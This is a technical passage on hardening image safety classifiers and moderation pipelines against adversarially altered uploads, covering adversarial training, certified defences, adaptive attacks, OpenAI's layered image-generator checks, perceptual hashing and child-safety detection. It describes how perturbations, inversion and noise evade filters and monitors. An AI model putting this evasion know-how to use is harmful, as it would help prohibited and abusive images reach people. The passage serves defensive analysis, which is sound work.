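The combined detector's 91.0% comes from attacking its two parts separately. A joint attack of the same strength could not lower that figure, because it would have to fool both parts with one file, which is harder. But if the attacker has all of LAION's detector, that part stops contributing, and the guaranteed figure falls to the robust encoder's 82.8%.

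The combination also causes many more false alarms. Among 10,000 pictures of which 100 are pornographic, LAION's detector would wrongly flag about 180 and the combination about 1,030. Both would catch nearly all 100 if nobody had altered them, so the share of flags that are correct would fall from 36% to 9%. This may be acceptable when filtering training data, where losing a harmless picture matters little, but it would be hard to justify on a social network, where every false alarm affects someone's post.

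### Training on altered images

Training on images with ordinary alterations takes less compute than adversarial training because it doesn't require searching for the worst change to each image. AugMix puts each training image through several random chains of simple edits, blends the results with the original, and trains the model to give similar outputs for the original and the blends. PixMix blends training images with fractals and other intricate patterns.

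In the linear classifier, training on an altered copy T(x) with the same label as x pushes this quantity towards zero:

w · (T(x) − x)

Training a classifier on blurred images teaches it to ignore one direction of change. The benefit extends to similar alterations, such as a slightly stronger blur, because they change the image in nearly the same direction. But a 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so it can change in that many independent directions. Even if training made the classifier fully robust to 10,000 of them, over 140,000 would remain, and an alteration computed to fool the classifier can use any of those.

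Faint random noise covers every direction in which an image can change, but it moves the classifier's score so little that training on it does little to change the model's weights.

The results match this account. In Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, AugMix helped with ordinary corruptions but hardly at all against optimised settings. Training on a particular distortion can greatly improve robustness to it, as it did in the LAION-C experiment.

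This makes the method useful against people who rely on a known set of editing tricks, such as the advertisers on Chinese social networks. A developer has to add the alterations to harmless training pictures as well. If only the prohibited pictures had noisy copies, the model could learn to treat noise itself as a sign of prohibited content and flag harmless grainy photographs. The alterations must also leave the content recognizable, or the model will learn to flag static.

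### Certified defence

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the image below a stated size can alter the classifier's output. Unlike testing, the proof covers even attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet.

The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the majority verdict. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each number and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority verdict. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the majority verdict stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below:

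R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof rests on how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the whole cloud moves by d. For small d, the old and new clouds are nearly the same, so the share of copies with each verdict cannot change much. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, where the majority's share falls to:

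Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Ford and colleagues' formula for the nearest error uses the same geometry but requires a flat boundary. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.2, at least 68% of the noisy copies still get the same verdict. But a distance of 0.32 is tiny. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 numbers, it changes each by 0.0008, about a fifth of one grey level out of 255. An attacker could instead change only about 6,700 of the numbers by one full level each.

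More noise gives a larger radius, but the classifier still has to recognise the noisy copies. The changes in *UnsafeBench*, of up to 0.01 per number, can have an L2 distance of 3.88. Covering that distance with p = 90% would require a σ of about 3, which is three times the difference between black and white and would leave nothing in the picture recognisable.

A higher p also increases the radius, but the operator can only estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same verdict, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same verdict, the radius is 0.95, which is about 50% larger but takes 100 times as much computation. Even the smaller sample requires running the classifier 1,000 times on every upload.

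Recolouring and cropping move a picture much further than these distances. The greyscale conversion described earlier moves a picture by about 71, over 200 times the radius of 0.32. Cropping and enlarging a picture puts different content at most pixel positions. If this changes the numbers by 0.1 on average, the distance is at least 39. The classifier may still flag such pictures, but the proof does not guarantee it. Researchers have developed versions that use random rotations or colour changes instead of noise, but each guarantee covers only its own type of alteration.

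The guarantee also applies to wrong verdicts. If the majority verdict on a prohibited picture is "safe", it will remain "safe" when the picture is changed slightly.

Other certified methods limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, and they have often reduced accuracy a lot. One older entry on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to eight steps, but it classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues included LipSim, a certified measure of image similarity, in their test on pornographic pictures. Its better version detected 65.8% of them unaltered and 26.2% under attack. The attack could change every number by up to eight steps, which could exceed the distance that LipSim's proof covers. The uncertified robust CLIP did much better on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

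### Cleaning and standardising the input

Operators can also process each picture before classifying it. Compression and light blurring remove fine detail, where many computed changes are concentrated. Rounding pixel values removes small differences in brightness or colour. More complex methods use an image generator to redraw the picture without the suspected perturbation. Operators can add any of these steps to an existing classifier without retraining it.

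Many of these methods have failed because they block the attacker's usual search without removing the classifier's errors. Suppose the operator rounds each number in the linear example to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A change of 0.01 leaves about nine in ten numbers with the same rounded value, but it pushes about one in ten across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The average movement is still 0.01, so the classifier's total still falls by about 1.5.

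A defence that rounds values would appear highly robust if tested only with PGD, an ordinary gradient attack, even if it achieved nothing. An extremely small change to the input usually leaves the rounded values the same, so nearly every gradient is zero and PGD cannot determine how to change the image. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating gradients and apply it only when checking the result.

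Randomness can cause a similar problem. RobustBench generally excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation for each picture, because many of them only make gradient attacks harder. It makes an exception for methods with proven robustness, such as randomised smoothing. Compression and random resizing were among the broken defences in Ford and colleagues' noise tests.

Standardising works better when an alteration is exactly reversible. In the 2026 audit of commercial services, 423 pictures got past Amazon's service when their colours were inverted. Inverting such a file again restores the original, which the service had flagged. An operator who submitted each upload along with its negative, and blocked the upload if the service flagged either, would have caught all 423. This would double the number of queries and cause some extra false alarms, though nobody has measured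 how many. It would not help with noise or blur, which are not exactly reversible, and an attacker could combine either with inversion.

Removing irrelevant parts of a picture, as Malèna does, also standardises the input. It adds a new way to fail, because the system must first find the relevant part.

### Adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks can fail because the classifier is secure or because a defence disrupts those particular attacks. An adaptive attack distinguishes these cases. The tester studies how the defence works, identifies which part of the standard attack it disrupts, and designs an attack that avoids that disruption. This takes skill and time, and RobustBench notes that by definition nobody can standardise it. The site therefore ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, whether with AutoAttack or an attack designed for the model.

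MeanSparse, for example, is a defence that failed this test. It modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations in the network's internal values around their average. The idea is that these variations carry much of a perturbation's effect but little useful information. MeanSparse appeared to set new records when tested with AutoAttack. Another defence, based on differential equations, made a similar addition to an existing model. The table compares both defences with the models they started from, using figures from RobustBench and, in the third row, its CIFAR-100 ranking.

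| Defence | AutoAttack | With an adapted attack | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the CIFAR-10 leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to another CIFAR-10 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, added to the CIFAR-100 leader | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Differential-equation defence, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In every case the apparent gain disappeared, and the defended model was slightly worse than the original. These small deficits may not be real, since the original models faced less specialised attacks. The testers defeated the last defence with an especially simple attack, in which they computed perturbations on the original model and transferred them to the defended one.

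The leading ImageNet model in this section's first table also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.1% score comes from AutoAttack alone, so the true figure may be a few points lower. This would not change the overall conclusion, because a similar model without MeanSparse scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues checked.

Weaker defences have lost much more. One method keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the output change abruptly and the gradients misleading. Its robust accuracy fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% after the testers repeated a random search that needs no gradients. A separate adaptive test on another model with the same defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

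### PerspectiveVision

PerspectiveVision is the most robust image safety classifier that Qu and colleagues tested, with an average robust accuracy of 0.952. It is a version of LLaVA that they fine-tuned on 80% of the *UnsafeBench* images. It labels each image as safe or unsafe and gives the category of any unsafe image. It is also accurate on unaltered images, with an average F1 of 0.836 on five external datasets, compared with 0.830 for GPT-4V.

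Qu and colleagues attacked 500 images that it had classified correctly from the remaining 20% of *UnsafeBench*, and 500 from an outside collection of AI-generated pictures. They used the same four kinds of change as before, all with an L∞ budget of 0.01:

| Test images | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
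| AI-generated pictures | 0.966 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.912 |

Like the earlier averages, 0.952 overstates robustness against an attacker who can try all four methods on each picture. Robust accuracy would then be at most 0.926, and it would fall to 0.808 if each method succeeded on different pictures. For the AI-generated pictures, the range is 0.648 to 0.884.

These scores are surprisingly high for a model that had no adversarial training, and well above ordinary LLaVA's. Fine-tuning may have made the verdicts more confident, so flipping them takes a larger change.

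The attack may also have been a poor match for the new model. Against LLaVA, it searched for image changes that made a particular answer more likely, and Qu and colleagues report using the same setup for PerspectiveVision. But they had trained PerspectiveVision to answer in its own fixed format. If the search targeted wording that the model no longer uses, it could fail on pictures where a better search would succeed. PGD had already missed many errors in ordinary LLaVA.

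A few routine checks would help tell these explanations apart. When Croce and colleagues evaluated their robust encoders on a separate image-similarity task, they increased the budget until robust accuracy reached zero, as it should if the attack works properly. They also ran up to 1,000 iterations to see whether a longer search found more errors, and tried an attack that does not use gradients. Qu and colleagues report no such checks for PerspectiveVision and tested only one budget, with at most 100 iterations.

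An adaptive test would go further and measure progress by the model's actual verdict in its own format. It would also attack the image encoder, since doing so was enough to defeat ordinary CLIP. PerspectiveVision might do well on such a test. So far, its average score of 0.952 covers only four fixed methods, and there is no figure for visible noise, recolouring or cropping, which people who send prohibited pictures are more likely to use.

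## Protection from the rest of the system

A prohibited picture that gets past an image safety classifier may still fail another check. For this reason, the 2026 audit of commercial services advised operators to use classifiers as one check among several. How much a second check helps depends largely on whether it misses the same pictures as the first.

### When two filters miss the same pictures

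Suppose two filters each miss 10% of prohibited pictures, and a picture gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same pictures, together they miss 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let p and q be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then:

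P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With both rates at 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% × ρ. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% for independent errors.

A second filter also has false alarms of its own. The next table assumes independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 1% for each filter:

| Rule | Prohibited pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
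| One filter alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either filter flags | 1% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 0.01% |

The altered advertisements that Yuan and colleagues collected on Chinese social networks in 2018 suggest that detectors' errors can overlap considerably in practice. Each of the four detectors in the study missed 60% to 72% of the advertisements. If their errors had been independent, 16% to 22% of the advertisements would have got past all four, but 35.6% did. Some of those may have been harmless pictures that the study counted by mistake and the detectors correctly passed. Still, overlapping errors are unsurprising among detectors that all look for nudity in the same pixels.

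Checks that use different evidence, such as the wording of a request or the history of an account, have less reason to fail together.

### Three checks in an image generator

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) describes three checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator from April 2026 that has since had successors. Text classifiers examine the request before generation starts. A monitor, a vision-language model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then examines all the text and pictures going into the generator. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it. If any check finds a violation, the user gets no picture.

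OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting pictures broke the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 the check on the request and the check on the picture would each have caught:

| | Request check caught it | Request check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
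| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The request check caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the image check missed, which reduced the miss rate from 12.7% for the image check alone to 3.9% for the two together. If their errors were independent, the two together would have missed about 20 pictures instead of 27. The correlation between their errors is only 0.08 and may be partly chance.

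The generator also has a thinking mode, in which it can reason and search the web before generating a picture. In this mode, the image check missed 107 of 464 violating pictures, and the request check missed 242, just over half. Both checks missed the same 58 pictures, close to the 56 expected if their errors were independent. Even with nearly independent errors, the combination still missed 12.5% of the violating pictures because each check was weaker than in the standard mode.

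Despite this, the two modes would have shown users unsafe pictures at nearly the same rate, 0.9% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. In thinking mode, the model produced harmless pictures for more of the adversarial requests, so there were fewer unsafe pictures for the filters to catch.

These percentages depend on the test. When OpenAI used Images 2.0 as a baseline for version 2.5 in September, 1.64% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture, nearly twice the April figure. The main 2.5 model's rate was 1.09%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

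Neither system card reports a test with altered input pictures, so the low correlation may not hold for an attacker who uses them. The request check reads only text, so changing the pixels doesn't affect it. If the wording of the request seems innocent, the attacker only has to get past the monitor. The monitor examines both the input and the output, so a weakness in it could affect both checks.

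However, the generator redraws the picture, so a perturbation that hides prohibited content from the monitor in the input may not survive in the output, which the monitor also checks. Since version 2.5, OpenAI has also analysed the input picture and the prompt together, to catch harmful edits that neither would reveal alone. How much these safeguards help against altered pictures is unknown. A social network has no equivalent of the output check, because it publishes the file the user uploaded.

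### Matching uploads to known pictures

Many prohibited pictures circulate repeatedly, so an operator can look for copies of pictures that people have already identified. A perceptual hash suits this task because it is a fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little. An ordinary cryptographic hash would work poorly, since changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint completely.

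*It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a typical algorithm computes a picture's fingerprint. The algorithm simplifies the picture, for example by smoothing it or converting its colours. It then measures features of the whole picture that ordinary edits tend not to change, and rounds the measurements to a string of ones and zeros. The distance between two fingerprints is the fraction of positions at which they differ, so two 64-bit fingerprints that differ in 8 places are at a distance of 0.125. A program reports a match if the distance is below a chosen threshold, which security researchers have mostly set between 0.1 and 0.4.

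Because of this tolerance, matching still works after many ordinary edits. In one of the paper's examples, someone cropped and resized a political photograph and added words to a campaign sign, but Google's reverse image search found the original.

A wider matching distance catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. An idealised example shows how quickly the second problem grows. Suppose that for two unrelated pictures, each of the 64 bits is equally likely to agree or differ, like a coin toss. The chance that they differ in at most k places is:

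P(match) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, k)] ÷ 2⁶⁴

Here C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of 64. The last column below assumes that an operator compares a million harmless uploads with a list of a million known pictures.

| Differences allowed | Distance | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | Harmless uploads wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.09 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² | 5 |
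| 8 | 0.13 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 280 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9,900 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 204,000 |

An altered copy that differs from its original in nine places would go undetected at the second setting. The third setting would catch it but would also produce more than 9,600 extra false matches. At a distance of 0.3, practically every upload would match something on the list. A threshold that works for comparing a few thousand pictures can therefore be useless at the scale of a social network.

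Longer fingerprints greatly reduce accidental matches in this calculation, which assumes that fingerprints are as random as coin tosses. But many real pictures share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so unrelated pictures will match more often than the formula predicts.

Perceptual hashing is not secure against someone who tries to defeat it. Hao and colleagues found in 2021 that small deliberate changes could often stop commercial image search engines from finding the original picture. These search engines may use different algorithms and thresholds from the systems that look for prohibited pictures.

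Hash matching and a classifier can each catch altered pictures that the other misses. A faint perturbation computed to fool a classifier may not change the picture's hash much, so a known picture may still match. Someone altering a known picture therefore has to defeat both checks with the same file. A new picture has no stored hash to match, so of the two checks, only the classifier can detect it.

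### Child-safety detection

Companies combine hash matching, classifiers and human review to find child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends perceptual hashing for known material, including resized or compressed copies. An operator needs both matching software and a list of hashes. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation offer such lists or a matching service based on them. For new material, the guide recommends classifiers built to detect it. OpenAI's general moderation model can't replace these classifiers for images, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

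OpenAI compares pictures in its own products with known material from Thorn's library and with material that its child-safety team has flagged. A picture that evades detection once can therefore become known material if the company finds it later. This could help greatly against people who post many versions of the same picture. The largest campaign in the Chinese study used 1,238 variants of one picture, and the fingerprint of one variant might have matched many of the others.

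OpenAI offers its November 2026 classifier free to vetted organisations. It would flag an estimated 48% fewer images than the company's older tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the older tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so reviewers would check about 420 harmless images instead of 900. An operator could use the time saved to review the extra flags from a lower threshold, which might catch some altered images that would otherwise pass.

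Early users measured the classifier's performance in different ways. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at one company, fal, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The fal and invideo AI figures cover only flagged images, so they don't show how many abusive images the classifier missed.

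OpenAI's (2026) model card for the classifier has sections on offline and online evaluation, demographic performance, partner testing and known limitations. No section heading mentions altered images, though one of the evaluations could include some. The 48% estimate covers ordinary uploads, not deliberate evasion.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and says OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video. Organisations that want access to the classifier must have a way to review what it flags and report abuse to NCMEC. Coop, ROOST's free review tool, works with the classifier and provides both, along with records of decisions and a process for appeals.

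Operators have legal reasons to avoid both kinds of error. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, possessing this material is a crime in most of the world, and each viewing harms the child in it again. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline before they need to make a report, and to keep records that investigators may request. Reporting duties vary by country. A wrong report could put an innocent person under suspicion of a serious crime, so there is a strong reason to have a trained person examine a flag before the operator reports it.

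### The load on reviewers

Human reviewers can correct a classifier's false alarms, but only if there are few enough to review. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 0.1% of which are unsafe. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless uploads, reviewers will have 9,990 false alarms to check. At a minute each, this would take one person about 21 eight-hour days.

If the classifier catches 90% of the unsafe uploads, it finds 900, and only 8% of its flags are correct. This share depends heavily on how common unsafe pictures are:

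| Share of uploads that are unsafe | Unsafe pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

All three rows describe the same classifier. ROOST praises OpenAI's model card for explaining that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A developer who tests on equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures would measure 99% precision for this classifier.

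The size of the review queue is also a poor guide to whether people are evading the classifier. If altering the pictures let half of the 900 in the middle row escape, the total number of flags would fall by only 4%, from 10,890 to 10,440, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. User reports and regular checks of a random sample of passed pictures would be better ways to detect evasion.

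The largest services flag too many images for people to review them all, even at a minute each. OpenAI's tools generate 4 billion images a week, so a 1% false-alarm rate would occupy more than 16,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's guide therefore recommends human review for high-confidence or high-severity flags, which leaves automated systems to decide the rest. An attacker would want an altered picture to be among those decided automatically. If the alteration lowers the picture's score from 0.95 to 0.55, the picture is still above a threshold of 0.5, but it may no longer be sent to a reviewer.

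### Limits on accounts

Finding an alteration that evades the classifier usually takes several tries, so an operator can make evasion harder by limiting the number of tries. OpenAI's guide recommends rate limits, account controls and monitoring for repeat misuse. An upload limit does little against someone who already has an alteration that works. It doesn't affect most people, but it could seriously inconvenience a wedding photographer who uploads 800 pictures in an afternoon.

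An operator can also close accounts that submit prohibited pictures. Suppose an honest user posts 40 harmless pictures a month and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of pictures at random. If a single flag closed an account, this user would have a 99% chance of losing theirs within a year. If closing an account required three flags in a month, the chance over the same year would be just under 9%.

The more lenient rule also lets a dishonest sender get more pictures through. Suppose 30% of someone's altered pictures pass, about the rate for salt-and-pepper noise against OpenAI's service in the 2026 audit. This sender would get an average of 0.43 pictures through per account under the strict rule and 1.29 under the lenient one. With 1,314 accounts, the number behind the largest Chinese campaign, the totals would be about 560 and 1,690 pictures respectively.

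In practice, false alarms fall repeatedly on certain people, and both rules work worse for them. A life-drawing teacher or a surgeon who posts case photographs might trigger the classifier every week. Counting only flags that a reviewer has confirmed would protect them, but it would again take up reviewers' time.

Penalties can also increase gradually. When someone tries to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now displays a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America. A user wrongly flagged once therefore loses access for a day. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

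To stop people from getting around enforcement by opening new accounts, operators can look for signals that link accounts. OpenAI suggests using usernames, email addresses and device IDs. It also asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each of their users, partly so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the developer's whole organisation. For privacy, it tells them to hash any email address or username they use as an identifier. Linking accounts can also harm honest users, since a ban that follows a device can shut out other members of the household. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, and a mistaken signal could affect someone on several services.

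### Reviewing unusual-looking pictures

An operator could send pictures that look altered to review, regardless of the classifier's score. This might catch a photographic negative or a very noisy copy that the classifier passes. However, many harmless pictures also look unusual, including X-rays, posters, photographs taken in the dark and scans of old prints.

In an invented example, a million uploads include 1,000 unsafe pictures, and 200 of those are altered copies that the classifier would pass. A detector of unusual pictures catches 90% of the altered copies, or 180, but also flags 5% of harmless uploads. Reviewers would then have to look at 49,950 harmless pictures, five times as many as the classifier sends them and about 278 for every altered copy they find. The detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.02% to flag only one harmless picture for every altered copy it catches.

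Reviewers would also see many private photographs that nobody had reason to suspect. A second automatic check on a cleaned or standardised copy, like the inverted copies described earlier, would avoid much of this intrusion but would need more computing and add some false alarms. Optimised attacks might also get past a detector of unusual pictures, as they often did in Sehwag and colleagues' experiments.

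The operator could instead restrict this kind of review to accounts with a confirmed violation. If those accounts sent 1% of the harmless uploads, reviewers would see about 500 harmless pictures instead of 49,950. But the review would miss any altered picture sent from a new account or from a hijacked account with a clean record.
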